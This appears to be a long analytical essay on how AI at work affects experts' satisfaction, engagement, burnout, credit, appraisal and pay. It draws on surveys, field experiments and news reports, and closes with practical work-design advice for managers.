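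Employees can be satisfied but disengaged, or engaged but close to burnout. An analyst two years from retirement may report being very satisfied with her job because she has a good salary and colleagues she likes, yet approve AI drafts without much interest in them. A junior doctor may be enthusiastic on the ward all day and worn out every evening, and her enthusiasm may be part of the problem if it leads her to take on extra shifts. A survey that measured only engagement would give her a high score and miss her exhaustion.

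Many technology workers seem both excited and exhausted. *How tech workers are feeling in 2026* (Segal and Rachitsky, 2026) reports the second annual survey by a newsletter about building technology products. According to Huxiu's *科技从业者情绪调查* (2026), about 6,000 people took part and 97.2% said AI had made them more capable. But the share with at least moderate burnout rose from 44.7% to 54.7% in a year. The survey probably reached mostly the newsletter's readers, and different people may have answered each year, so I wouldn't put much weight on the ten-point rise.

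### Small effects in national surveys

The longest-running evidence comes from a representative German panel that followed workers from 2000 to 2020. Giuntella, Stella and König (2025) limited their analysis of it to people who had started work before 2010, when AI was still rare. This makes it less likely that people chose AI-exposed jobs because of AI.

The study first measured workers' exposure to AI by the overlap between their occupation's tasks and AI patents. By that measure, exposed workers' job satisfaction, life satisfaction and worries about job security didn't change significantly after 2010. Their health improved slightly, and they worked about half an hour less per week without losing income. The study's second measure was whether people said in 2020 that they used AI at work at least weekly. Those who did had become slightly less satisfied with their jobs and lives, by about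 0.05 standard deviations.

The two results are compatible, since many people in exposed occupations had presumably never used an AI system. A fall of 0.05 standard deviations is also tiny. On a five-point satisfaction scale like the Finnish one, it is equivalent to one worker in 24 dropping one point. The data come from a country with strong job protection and stop two years before ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence about an analyst whose first drafts now come from a model.

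Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen (2026), in *AI and Worker Well-Being*, analysed newer data from a 2023 survey of 5,742 employees in Finland, which had a 71% response rate. Only 9% worked with AI themselves, and 1.7% (99 people) said it was "totally true" that AI was an essential part of their work. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, before and after adjusting for age, occupation, education, health, industry and other characteristics.

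| Group | Satisfaction, before | Satisfaction, after | Engagement, before | Engagement, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works with AI | +0.16* | +0.06 | +0.25* | +0.12* |
| AI is essential to the job | +0.21 | +0.16 | +0.46* | +0.36* |

Asterisks mark differences significant at the 5% level. The comparison group is people in workplaces without AI for the first row, and everyone who doesn't use AI for the second.

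AI users were more satisfied than other people, mostly because they tended to have management or professional jobs, which people generally like more. After adjusting for this, hardly any difference remained. The survey found no link with satisfaction among the 99 heaviest users, but that group was too small to rule one out. The plausible range runs from about zero to a gain of 0.35 standard deviations, which would be substantial.

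The engagement result is clearer, and it isn't small for the heaviest users. But enthusiastic people may be the first to try new tools, or managers may give them the tools first. Bryson and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for earnings and months in work over the previous 13 years. The adjustment helps account for differences in ability, but less so for differences in enthusiasm. The survey's broad definition of AI included machine translation and speech recognition, so some of these people may never have used a chatbot.

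Other surveys find weak links between AI use and life satisfaction, both positive and negative. *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress* found that employed adults in the United States in 2026 who used AI for more kinds of task were slightly more satisfied with their lives. Satisfaction was 0.11 standard deviations higher for each additional standard deviation of AI use, after adjustment for income, occupation and working from home. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, which covers more than 8,000 employees in the European Union, found a weak link between AI use and lower life satisfaction and financial security.

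The findings may differ because the researchers counted different things as exposure. The European study's measure includes algorithms that assign work and systems that track employees. An analyst who asks a model to check her figures is in a very different position from one whose employer uses software to count her keystrokes.

### Robots as a yardstick

European workers have already lived through one large wave of automation, the spread of industrial robots. *Robots, meaning, and self-determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2024) estimates that doubling the number of robots lowers the meaningfulness of work by 0.9% and autonomy by 1%. The study uses instrumental variables, a statistical method that tries to isolate the part of robot adoption unrelated to how workers already felt.

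The researchers calculate that work in food and drink companies would become 6.8% less meaningful if robot use there rose 7.5-fold, to the level of carmakers. That is roughly the 0.9% loss from one doubling multiplied by 7.5. If each further doubling took off another 0.9% instead, the loss would be only about 2.6%, so the larger estimate depends on how one extrapolates from the 0.9%.

The small figure is an average over everyone in an industry, including accountants, so the loss on the factory floor could have been greater. Routine work made the loss of autonomy worse, whereas working with computers offset it completely. The researchers interpret this to mean that people who work with computers control the machine. That is mildly encouraging for experts, but industrial robots do physical tasks such as welding and lifting, so the finding may not apply to software that writes an expert's report.

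### Fear of losing the job

Workers are less engaged, more burned out and more likely to look for another job when they fear that technology will eliminate theirs. *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* (Makridis) uses a Gallup panel that surveyed US workers four times between 2023 and early 2026, and compares the same people at different times. When they thought technology was at least somewhat likely to eliminate their job within five years, their engagement was 0.20 standard deviations lower than when they didn't, their job satisfaction was 0.19 lower and their burnout was 0.18 higher. They were also 4.1 percentage points more likely to be actively looking for another job.

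Comparing each person's answers over time accounts for the fact that some people answer every question gloomily, but events could still change fear and engagement together. If the analyst's department freezes hiring, she may start to worry about AI and also have to cover for two missing colleagues. Burnout might also come before the fear and make people more pessimistic about the future.

Frequent use of AI doesn't seem to reassure people about their jobs. In most waves of the panel, people who used it at least several times a week were more than twice as likely as less frequent users to think they would very probably lose their job to technology. In the Finnish figures, 15.5% of those who worked with AI felt that technology threatened to replace their contribution, compared with 5.4% in workplaces without AI. Occupation must explain some of this, since people use AI most in the jobs where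 it can do most. But the link between frequent use and fear was much weaker among Gallup's respondents who felt respected at work or thought their organisation cared about their well-being.

In early 2026, about 19% of US workers thought AI was somewhat or very likely to eliminate their job. If this fear lowers their engagement by the full 0.20 standard deviations, average engagement across the workforce falls by only 0.04 standard deviations. In Finland, the share who felt threatened barely changed between 2018 (7.9%) and 2023 (7.8%). Bryson and colleagues think this may reflect the country's safety net and high trust.

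### Who is resigning

SmarterArticles' *Mass AI Job Losses Have Not Arrived* (2026) retells several newspaper stories of people who left good careers because of AI. Chris, a software engineer who had written corporate code for a decade, joined the police. He said AI had taken much of the thinking and fun out of coding, and that corporate work no longer felt secure. Vanessa Hsia left public relations after nearly ten years to study comparative literature, and mentioned burnout and an industry that preferred quantity to quality. Jim O'Quinn, a graphic designer in Ontario, felt that AI had devalued what he offered and now runs a personal-training business.

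None of them gave lost meaning as the only reason for leaving. Chris might have stayed if the job had been either secure or fun.

A survey from October 2026 seems to show that such departures are common. SThree's *Scientists and engineers leaving jobs that AI has changed* reports that 16% of professionals in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) had seen colleagues leave in the past year after AI changed their work "beyond recognition". It also reports that 14% had seen colleagues leave for AI-related reasons involving reduced career progression, and 13% because of unsustainable workloads. The polling company YouGov questioned 4,126 STEM employees in Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan between July and September.

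That is a large sample from a reputable pollster, but the 16% is the share of respondents who have seen a colleague leave, not the share who resigned. Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers in 25 teams of 40, and one person resigns from each of four teams. Of the 996 who remain, 156, or 16%, have seen a colleague leave, although only 0.4% of the engineers resigned. In smaller teams the same 16% would mean more resignations, so the survey is compatible with a wide range of resignation rates.

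Respondents also had to judge why someone else left. People who resign often give their colleagues a polite reason, and leaving "after AI changed their work" doesn't necessarily mean leaving because of it. The press release doesn't include the full question.

In its press release, SThree tells employers that retention is increasingly important and that a more fluid market gives them a chance to hire experienced specialists. It has a commercial interest in the subject because it is a specialist recruiter, according to The Global Recruiter's *$773 billion ‘productivity gap’ in STEM*.

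Data on people who actually moved are much rarer. Official counts of resignations, such as the monthly US figures, don't record the reason or whether AI had changed the job. The best available substitute again comes from Finland, where Bryson and colleagues linked the 2018 survey to government registers and followed the respondents until 2023. Those who feared that technology would replace them were no more likely than similar people to change occupation or return to studying. They were also no more likely to lose their jobs, except in the pandemic year of 2020.

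This is better evidence than a survey of what people intend to do, but it would miss many of the resignations that worry employers, because an engineer who takes an engineering job at another company hasn't changed occupation. Roughly 300 people had reported the fear, four years before ChatGPT. Fear may also keep people where they are, because someone who expects fewer jobs in her field has good reason to keep hers. So the claim that AI is driving experts to resign in large numbers remains unproven, and the Gallup result on job searches is the strongest hint for it.

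### Doctors' notes and a disowned study of scientists

AI may reduce burnout when it takes over a task that people never wanted. Doctors spend a lot of time typing up notes on their appointments, often in the evening. An ambient AI scribe listens to the conversation with the patient and drafts the note, which the doctor then corrects and signs.

*Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout* reviews the trials. The most convincing one randomly assigned 66 American practitioners to get an AI scribe earlier or later, so researchers could compare those who had it with those still waiting. The scribe lowered burnout by 0.44 points (95% interval 0.25 to 0.62) on a measure of exhaustion and detachment from other people.

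In a second trial, 160 people used two brands of scribe in random order. Burnout fell with both brands, and the difference between them was too small to matter. But because everybody had a scribe, the trial can't show how much burnout would have fallen without one. The same goes for a study of 263 clinicians at several centres, in which the share with burnout dropped from 51.9% to 38.8% after they started using the software. Participants in both studies also knew they had a new tool, and hope alone may have cheered some of them up.

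Even so, the results make sense. A doctor who types less can look at the patient, so the scribe may give her more of the work she trained for. The cancer specialists whose intuition was "rusting", by contrast, had handed over part of their judgement. For the analyst, the nearest equivalent to the doctor's typing is probably formatting tables and tracking down references.

The benefit will last only if the hospital lets doctors keep some of the time saved. If it adds three patients to every clinic, the exhaustion may well return. The technology workers in Segal and Rachitsky's survey already feared extra work for the same pay more than layoffs, according to Huxiu.

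In May 2025 MIT said it had no confidence in the data or findings of a famous 2024 paper by a doctoral student there, and asked for the paper to be withdrawn from public view. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* had appeared to show the opposite case, in which AI took the part of the job that people loved. It reported that a large company had given its materials scientists an AI tool that came up with candidate materials, and claimed that the scientists became far more productive while 82% became less satisfied with their work.

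Economists and journalists had widely cited the 82% figure by then, so it still appears in older articles. It isn't even weak evidence, because MIT's doubts include where the data came from. The paper's collapse removes this piece of evidence, but it doesn't suggest that scientists like such tools.

### How a small average can hide large changes

An average fall of 0.05 standard deviations could mean that everyone who uses AI feels very slightly worse, or that some feel much worse while others feel better. For example, if 15 of every 100 users fall by a full standard deviation, 20 gain half of one and the other 65 don't change, the losses total 15 standard deviations and the gains 10, so the average still falls by 0.05. Journalists could therefore find people who feel much worse even though the average barely changes.

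The survey of technology workers suggests that reactions do divide like this. Huxiu reports that nearly half the respondents felt AI had strengthened their abilities, while 14% felt it had shaken the foundations of their profession and 5% felt it had made them less valuable. Only 3% said it hadn't changed how they saw themselves professionally. Designers and researchers were the most anxious.

Reactions also differ by rank. *Why office workers are turning against AI* (Merchant, 2026) discusses an analysis of comments about AI in Glassdoor reviews of employers. Directors and other leaders were the most positive, and sales managers were positive by about two to one, while insurance claims adjusters were strongly negative. People who write reviews aren't typical employees, but a company that averaged responses from its directors and claims adjusters would learn little about either group.

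Gains and losses can also cancel out within one person. Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *AI in the Workplace*, distinguish a job's decency (basic conditions such as hours, pay and security) from its meaningfulness. In early 2024 they interviewed 24 people, eight each from information technology, healthcare and service work such as waiting tables, about their current jobs and a future with AI.

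The IT and healthcare workers expected better hours but a worse public image, because they thought outsiders would wrongly assume that AI did most of their work. The service workers didn't expect better hours, but they thought working with AI would sound impressive and raise their standing. A doctor who gets home earlier but feels less respected might well give her job the same score out of five as last year. The workers' expectations were mostly guesses. All eight IT workers used chatbots or coding assistants in their jobs, but the waiters and bartenders hardly used AI, and most of the doctors had little experience of it.

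Averaging survey results across the whole workforce also dilutes any effect on AI users. If AI had lowered engagement by half a standard deviation among the 9% of Finns who worked with it, the national average would have fallen by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Nikolova and colleagues, who ran the slogan experiment, likewise think average effects may be modest because AI isn't yet deeply integrated into most people's daily tasks. If so, the average effects could grow as AI use increases.

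The same problem is worse inside a single company. An employer would need about 6,300 staff who use AI and 6,300 who don't to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.05 standard deviations between them. For a difference of 0.20, the size of Gallup's engagement result, it would still need about 400 in each group. In a department of 30 analysts, the five best could lose their enthusiasm without the annual staff survey showing anything unusual.

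## Credit, appraisal and pay rules that managers can use

The manager of those 30 analysts can act before a survey detects the problem, because she already decides whose work to praise, what to ask at the annual review and who gets a bonus. These decisions mostly affect credit and recognition, and do less for an analyst who no longer enjoys the work or feels that it is hers. Researchers have tested few such practices on experts who use AI, so some of the best evidence comes from much simpler jobs.

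### Contribution statements

A contribution statement is a short note on who, or what, did each part of a piece of work. Most major scientific journals already require one from each co-author. IBM researchers borrowed the idea for their AI Attribution Toolkit, a questionnaire that turns a user's answers into a standard statement. Its three main questions, according to IBM Research's *AI is changing how we work*, are how much work the person did relative to the AI, what the AI contributed, and who reviewed and approved the result. According to a description on the site of OE Global, an open-education organisation, the questions are meant to show which decisions remained with people.

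For the hospital report, a long statement might read:

> An AI model wrote the first draft and the code for the charts. The analyst chose to compare the hospitals' booking systems. She rejected the draft's explanation, a shortage of nurses, and traced most of the delay to one booking system. She checked every figure against hospital records, rewrote the recommendations and approved the final version, and she is responsible for any errors.

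This shows her manager who found the booking system, which a bare "prepared with AI assistance" would not. A detailed statement could plausibly protect the analyst's credit if readers believe it, since workers who keep creative agency recover most of the AI penalty.

The toolkit relies on people to report their own AI use honestly, and they may have reason not to. An ambitious analyst could claim decisions that the model made. *What Shapes Writers' Decisions to Disclose AI Use?* cites studies in which writers were far less likely to credit AI than human collaborators. Honest people can also make mistakes. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) found that users misremember what they created with AI and what they created without it, so it is better to fill in the statement during the project than at the end.

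Software can also keep the record automatically. *CreditMap* (Bansal and Gangwani) describes a system for scientific research that logs people's exchanges with an AI model and sorts the contributions into roles. Over 45 sessions, it recorded an average of 6.7 different roles per session, compared with 4.7 under the journals' scheme. But such a log would also let a manager see how often someone had asked the AI for help, and Almog's freelancers used AI less, and did worse, when an evaluator could see that.

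A label can have the same effect. The IBM researchers became interested in the problem after surveying the company's own developers, who were supposed to tag any code they had written with an AI assistant. The developers were reluctant to tag it, and some said they would be embarrassed if colleagues knew. The engineers at Adidas gave up AI to avoid such labels. According to The Next Web, the executive Thomas Prommer found that crediting the outcome instead of the tool worked.

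Prommer gives no figures. His engineers disliked the footnote "cowritten by Claude", which named the software but not what the engineer had decided. A fuller statement might have bothered them less, though IBM Research concedes that nobody yet knows whether easier attribution will make people more open.

A record of AI use is still useful. In *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025), team members wanted to know which parts came from AI so that they could tell what needed checking. One said that without a record of who signed off on what, it was "a nightmare" to work out who was responsible or deserved credit. A sensible compromise is to keep the details of AI use with the work, where reviewers need them, and to praise the person for the result. When the analyst's manager presents the report to ministers, she can say that the analyst found the cause of the delays, without mentioning the software.

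### What an appraisal rewards

If an appraisal judges only output, the analyst will use whatever tools produce the best reports, which suits an employer who wants good reports. Judging only output also removes any reason to hide or exaggerate AI use. But good output can also come from luck. Suppose she signs off six AI drafts a year without checking them, and one draft in ten contains a serious error. The chance that all six are free of serious errors is 0.9⁶, or 53%. So in about half of all years, her reports will be as sound as those of a colleague who checks everything.

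Judging the analyst's decisions avoids this problem. Her manager could ask why she rejected the nursing shortage as an explanation, what evidence would change her mind, and what she would do if the booking data turned out to be wrong. Alessio Artuffo, who runs the learning platform Docebo, told reporters that what matters is whether the person behind the work can defend and fix it. An analyst who expects such questions has a reason to get to know the data, and knowing it may also make the report feel more like her own.

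These conversations take time and favour people who talk well. They also need a manager who knows enough to tell a good answer from a merely fluent one. To limit the time, the manager can pick one report at random each year and discuss it for an hour. The analyst can't know which report will be picked, so neglecting any of them is a risk.

WorldatWork, an association for pay professionals, relays experts' advice to teach managers about the AI penalty before reviews. That can't do much harm, but I doubt it is enough. Almog's scorers marked others down for relying on AI even though they had done the same job themselves, and many had known while doing it that someone would judge their own reliance on AI. A fixed list of questions about the work seems safer than an appeal to fairness.

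### Rankings of AI use

Counting AI use takes less effort than any other way to appraise people, but it is also the easiest to cheat. The usual unit is the token, which is about four characters of text. Fortune (2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that a prompt of one or two sentences takes about 30 tokens. An employee who has an AI model read a 300-page document once, for no reason, uses about 150,000 tokens (at 2,000 characters a page), as many as 5,000 short prompts.

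Amazon took down its ranking, called KiroRank after its AI coding tool Kiro, on 29 May 2026. Employees had set AI agents to unnecessary tasks to climb it, according to heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, which draws on the *Financial Times*. One employee told 404 Media that they had cheated after managers said they weren't using AI enough. Another, quoted in Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*, said that maximising the count "was the most fun I've had at work". The senior vice-president Dave Treadwell said the ranking had begun with good intentions but had led staff to inflate their use, which cost the company money.

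An Amazon spokesperson disputed part of this story, saying that employees had built the ranking as an experiment, that the company never formally approved it, and that Amazon doesn't treat AI use as a measure of performance. If so, the episode is more worrying for managers, because people wasted computing power for a place in an unofficial ranking. Meta had a similar ranking, which gave its top 250 users titles such as "Token Legend" and went offline two days after the press reported on it.

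Managers can use token counts to track what the software costs and to spot teams that never open an expensive tool, who may need training or a better tool. But token counts don't measure the quality of anyone's work. Ranking staff by tokens would put an expert who solves a problem with one well-chosen question near the bottom, below a colleague whose agent repeatedly rewrote the same file overnight.

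### Pay that doesn't fall when AI helps

Contracts that rule out pay cuts reduce the AI penalty that Kim and colleagues found. The evaluator may still believe that the worker made less effort, but can't pay them less for it. In the earlier version of the paper, a bonus written into the contract reduced the penalty but didn't remove it.

An employer could therefore promise that nobody's salary or agreed bonus will fall because they used AI. This addresses lost recognition and gives people less reason to hide their AI use, but it protects only pay already set by contract. Suppose an analyst on $80,000 gets annual raises of 2% instead of 4% because her manager thinks the software does her job. After five years she earns about $9,000 a year less than she would have, even though her pay was never cut. The promise would also have to cover raises and promotions, where it is much harder to enforce.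 For freelancers it may only move the penalty earlier, since a client who can't reduce the fee afterwards can offer less at the start.

Protecting staff from cuts also doesn't give them a share of what AI adds. Kim and colleagues report that 79% of participants in one study would raise pay after productivity grew, but only 52% would do so if the growth was credited to AI tools. In interviews by Ghosh and colleagues, one IT worker thought companies would fund AI by cutting the wages of the people who work with it, and three healthcare workers expected hospitals to do the same.

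Suppose AI saves a team of ten analysts $120,000 worth of work a year and costs $30,000. If the department gives a third of the remaining $90,000 to the team, each analyst gets $3,000. If it instead paid each analyst for the hours she saved, she would have a reason to exaggerate, because only she knows how many there were. A team share avoids that problem but gives each analyst a weaker incentive to find savings. Someone who finds a technique worth another $9,000 a year gets only $300 of it. She also gains when her colleagues use the technique, though, so she has a reason to show them how.

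The scheme will fail if the department tightens deadlines whenever staff save time. People who expect the time saved this year to become next year's target are better off hiding it, as the consultants and the worker with the long weekend did. A promise to leave targets alone for, say, two years would help, if staff trust the employer to keep it.

### Whether money can replace meaning

In the simple model of pay and meaning, a large enough raise can always make up for lost meaning. An employer can use the model to work out what raise would keep the analyst in the job, but not to predict how hard she will work.

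Kosfeld, Neckermann and Yang (2017) compared the two motives directly in *The effects of financial and recognition incentives across work contexts*. A research centre in Hangzhou, China, hired 413 students to spend about two hours typing survey answers into a database for 50 yuan (about $8). Some heard that researchers urgently needed the data, while others heard that someone had already entered it and that one researcher insisted on having it done again. The assistant showed by her manner that she thought this was pointless.

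Within each group, some students got only the flat wage. Others also got one yuan for every survey they completed, and the rest competed for an award, a smiley button given to whoever entered the most. The table gives the average number of answers entered, from the 2014 working paper *Knowing that You Matter, Matters!*.

| | Flat wage | Flat wage and piece rate | Flat wage and award |
|---|---|---|---|
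| Pointless task | 1,598 | 1,736 | 1,889 |
| Useful task | 1,844 | 1,941 | 1,853 |

Under the flat wage, students who thought the task useful entered 15.4% more answers than those who thought it pointless. The piece rate raised output on the pointless task by 8.6%, closing a little over half of the gap. Each survey had 151 questions, so a typical student under the piece rate completed about 11 surveys and earned roughly a fifth more than the flat wage. A higher rate might have closed the gap completely.

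There was no sign that money undermined the motivation of students who found the task useful. The piece rate had a somewhat smaller effect on them, but the difference could easily be due to chance. This evidence therefore gives employers no reason to fear that paying experts more will weaken their non-financial motives.

Salaried experts usually get a flat raise, which gives them no extra reason to do the next piece of work well. Piece rates would need something to count, and an analyst paid by the report would write more reports, probably worse ones. Higher pay is fair to offer and can persuade her to stay in a job that has lost its meaning, but it does not determine whether she will spend an evening wondering if a hospital's figures make sense.

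### Thank-you cards and awards

The smiley button, which cost almost nothing, raised output on the pointless task by 18.2%, more than the piece rate did, but made practically no difference on the useful task. Kosfeld and colleagues think that awards and useful work both appeal to people's wish to look good to themselves and others, and that someone who already has one therefore gains little from the other.

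By this reasoning, recognition should help most where AI has made a job feel pointless. But it would be cynical for a department to let the work lose its meaning and hand out badges instead. It would probably also fail, because surgeons may find a badge embarrassing by the second month, even if it cheers up students for two hours.

Recognition can also work when it comes as a surprise. In *Employee recognition and performance* (Bradler, Dur and colleagues, 2016), a German research institute hired 363 people, mainly students, to enter data for three hours in rooms of eight, at a flat €25. After two hours, some groups unexpectedly received thank-you cards signed by the head of the institute, and the researchers compared how much work people did in the last hour.

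| Who got a card | Rise in output, whole group | Rise among those with a card | Rise among those without |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 5.2% | 5.2% | – |
| The best three | 7.3% | 3.3% | more than 10% |
| The best one | 5.6% | close to zero | 6.6% |

The people who got no card improved most. Bradler and colleagues suggest that these people learned they were below the group's standard and wanted to catch up, while those who got a card felt some obligation to repay the kindness. The effect was weaker when only one person got a card, presumably because people learn little about where they stand from missing out on a single card.

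Neither experiment involved AI or senior experts. The workers were mostly students in one-off jobs, and their output was easy to count. Experts might react differently to a colleague's card. A data-entry worker who sees someone else get one can type faster, but an analyst who believes the winner merely let AI do more may feel cheated and not know how to improve.

A manager should therefore thank an expert for something specific. "You were the one who thought of checking the booking system" credits her with the central idea, which people doubt is the expert's own when AI is involved. "Great report" could equally apply to the software. This advice is an inference from the research on creative agency, but specific praise takes a minute and is hard to get badly wrong, as long as it is true.

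### AI on the organisation chart

Some employers present AI as a colleague. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leaders described AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its org chart.

The researchers, most of them from the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), then tested the effect of the label. Managers had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents containing deliberate errors. Some read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool. Others read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to them, and the rest read that they came from a human employee called Alex. The analysis covers 813 people.

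Across the whole sample, the label made no statistically significant difference to any of the main results. It did matter among managers whose own organisations already put AI on the chart:

| Managers with AI on their organisation's chart | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in finding errors (0 to 1) | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Asked for a further review | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
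| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% |

The figures in the last column are the average for the "AI tool" group plus the estimated effect of the label. Asking for a further review cost managers money if they had already found most of the errors, so they weren't just being polite. The "human employee" label produced no comparable fall in accuracy.

Emma Wiles says in HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that someone who makes a mistake in a spreadsheet thinks "I made a mistake", but if the spreadsheet were called Steve, they might come to believe that Steve made it.

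News reports have made the result sound more general than it is. Rogelberg (2026) wrote in *Fortune*, in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, that managers who reviewed the AI employee's work found fewer errors and felt less accountable, but did not mention the subgroup. BCG's summary of the original *Harvard Business Review* article for managers, *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), puts the drop at 18% and also attributes it to the managers in general. If organisations with AI on their charts were as common in the experiment as in the survey, the result rests on about 190 people divided among three groups. Such organisations also differ in other ways, although Wiles and colleagues found that company size, industry and managers' own AI use did not explain the pattern.

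*Fortune* also reports that the AI employee made people more worried about their jobs and less trusting, but in the paper the label had no detectable effect on job worries. The link comes from the survey, where managers whose leaders talk about AI as a colleague were more worried. Those leaders may have given them other reasons to worry. One manager quoted by Krass in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* was sure of the connection and described listing AI on the chart as a way to make staff feel easy to replace.

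The case for calling AI an employee is weak. Companies hope the label will make staff more willing to use AI, but the experiment found no such effect. Managers can therefore call it a tool without making staff less willing to use it.

### Blame without praise

Wiles advises giving every AI agent a human owner who answers for its mistakes. This is a good rule because software can't be disciplined, but on its own it could leave skilled staff worse off. Deepak, the IT developer whose managers credited his coding agents, said of his existing arrangement, "The praise goes to AI, but going through its content is our responsibility." The Next Web also states, without giving details, that Amazon blamed staff for an AI agent's mistakes and laid them off.

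In an invented example, an analyst gets all the credit and all the blame for the reports she writes with AI. A sound report gains her 10 points of reputation and a serious error loses her 30. If 90% of her reports are sound and 10% contain a serious error, she gains an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6 points per report. She then thinks of a more ambitious question, which would raise the gain from a sound report to 14 points but also raise the risk of a serious error to 15%. Her average gain would be 0.85 × 14 − 0.15 × 30 = 7.4 points, so she pursues it.

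Now suppose the software gets 70% of the credit and she still takes all the blame. The ordinary report is worth 0.9 × 3 − 3 = −0.3 points to her, and the ambitious one 0.85 × 4.2 − 4.5 = −0.93. She will choose the ordinary question and, if she can, avoid AI or leave the report to somebody else. She will still check for errors because she takes all the blame for them, so her manager may see a conscientious analyst and never learn what she would have found by asking the better question.

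The opposite mismatch exists too. According to the Work AI Institute's *Work AI Index* (2026), published by the software company Glean, 28% of workers blame their own mistakes on AI. Someone who takes credit for good AI output and blames the software for bad output has little reason to check it.

In both cases, whoever answers for a piece of work if it fails should get the credit if it succeeds. The analyst's name should go on the report, and she should present it to the minister. She also needs enough time to check the draft and the authority to reject it. If her department gives her an hour to approve 80 pages, the person who set that deadline should share the blame for what she misses.

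## Dividing work between experts and AI, and giving experts a say

The policy analyst's manager has to change the work itself to make the two days spent checking a report more interesting, since full credit for the report won't do that. Work design means deciding which tasks, choices and responsibilities make up a job. Psychologists were studying its effect on motivation long before AI could write a report.

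### Scoring a job

The best-known theory is the job characteristics model, which Hackman and Oldham (1976), in *Motivation through the Design of Work*, tested on 658 employees in 62 different jobs. In this model, people motivate themselves when they learn that they have personally done well at something they care about. Five features of a job make that more likely:

- Skill variety is how many different skills the job uses.
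- Task identity is how far the person completes a whole piece of work with a visible result.
- Task significance is how much the work affects other people.
- Autonomy is how much freedom the person has over schedule and methods.
- Feedback is how clearly the work itself shows her how well she is doing.

Skill variety, task identity and task significance make work feel meaningful. Autonomy makes people feel responsible for the results, and feedback tells them what the results are. Hackman and Oldham combined the five ratings into a motivating potential score:

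(skill variety + task identity + task significance) ÷ 3 × autonomy × feedback

With seven-point scales, the score runs from 1 to 343. The ratings in this table are invented to illustrate the analyst's case.

| The analyst's job | Skill variety | Task identity | Task significance | Autonomy | Feedback | Score | Simple sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the whole report | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 | 180 | 29 |
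| Reviews AI drafts | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 60 | 20 |
| Frames the problem and makes the final decision, with an AI draft in between | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 133 | 26 |

Task significance stays at 6 throughout because the reports affect the same patients. Giving the analyst back the start and end of the work recovers 73 of the 120 points she lost, although AI still does the drafting. The example may overstate the score for reviewing. If she learns little about how well she is doing when she finds no errors, her feedback rating might drop to 3, and the score for reviewing would be only 36.

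The exact scores deserve little trust. Because the formula multiplies, a very low rating for autonomy or feedback makes the whole score low, however varied the work is. But in Hackman and Oldham's own data, adding the five ratings predicted motivation slightly better than the formula did (a correlation of 0.51, against 0.46). They thought the difference too small to matter. *A review of research on the Job Characteristics Model* (Boonzaier, Ficker and Rust, 2001) found no good evidence for multiplying and recommended adding the ratings instead.

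The scoring method affects how large the loss looks. When the analyst becomes a reviewer, her job loses 67% of its motivating potential by the formula and 31% by the simple sum. If the same answers were numbered from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, the formula would give 100 and 24, a loss of 76%. But all these versions rank the three jobs in the same order, which is mainly what a manager needs to know when comparing ways to divide the work.

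Boonzaier and colleagues report that scores on the five features are strongly linked to satisfaction and motivation, but only weakly to performance and absence. Part of the link with satisfaction may arise because people usually rate their job and their feelings about it in the same questionnaire.

The score also doesn't measure whether the analyst is needed. In Gans's model, her work loses meaning as soon as a machine can write the report, even if nobody uses the machine and all five ratings stay the same.

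### An AI teammate that waits to be asked

Ghosh, Hassenzahl and Sadeghian (2026), in *The New Social Image*, used the motivating potential score to find out what kind of AI teammate makes a job worse. They showed 50 people four videos of an office meeting in which a team leader had an AI system on the table. Depending on the video, the system gave either good or poor advice, and it either spoke only when asked or kept joining in. When the team discussed holidays, for example, the good adviser suggested marking them in a shared calendar, while the poor one suggested everyone email the leader.

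Half the participants were supervisors in real life and answered as the team leader. The other half answered as members of his team. Both groups rated the leader's job on five-point scales, so the highest possible score was 125.

| AI teammate | Score from the leader's position | Score from a team member's position |
|---|---|---|
| Poor advice, only when asked | 46.0 | 48.3 |
| Poor advice, unprompted | 43.9 | 41.1 |
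| Good advice, only when asked | 50.2 | 40.8 |
| Good advice, unprompted | 21.5 | 18.1 |

The researchers conclude that less competent or less proactive AI generally made the leader's job more meaningful. But most of the difference comes from the AI that was both competent and proactive, which one participant thought had turned the leader into "TAI's assistant" (TAI was the AI's name). For the leader, good advice did no harm when the AI gave it only on request. A manager who wants to protect her staff's motivation could therefore keep the competent software and try turning off its unprompted suggestions.

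This is weak evidence for a policy. The participants imagined someone else's job after watching short scripted scenes, and nobody used the AI for even a week. The proactive version also interrupted people constantly, which may partly explain why participants disliked it. A system that left one useful comment in the margin of a report might bother an analyst much less.

### Choosing what to hand over

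The easiest tasks to hand over are those that people find pointless. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) apparently uses the same survey of workers as *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* to study such tasks. Workers said how much they agreed with five statements about each task, such as that it felt pointless or that they did it only to satisfy bureaucracy, and how much they would like AI to do all of it.

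When workers rated a task one standard deviation more pointless, their wish to hand it to AI was 0.39 points higher on a five-point scale. They also thought such tasks needed less human involvement. Ratings differed between tasks within the same job. One nurse, for example, saw a clear purpose in ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests but less in recording patients' vital signs.

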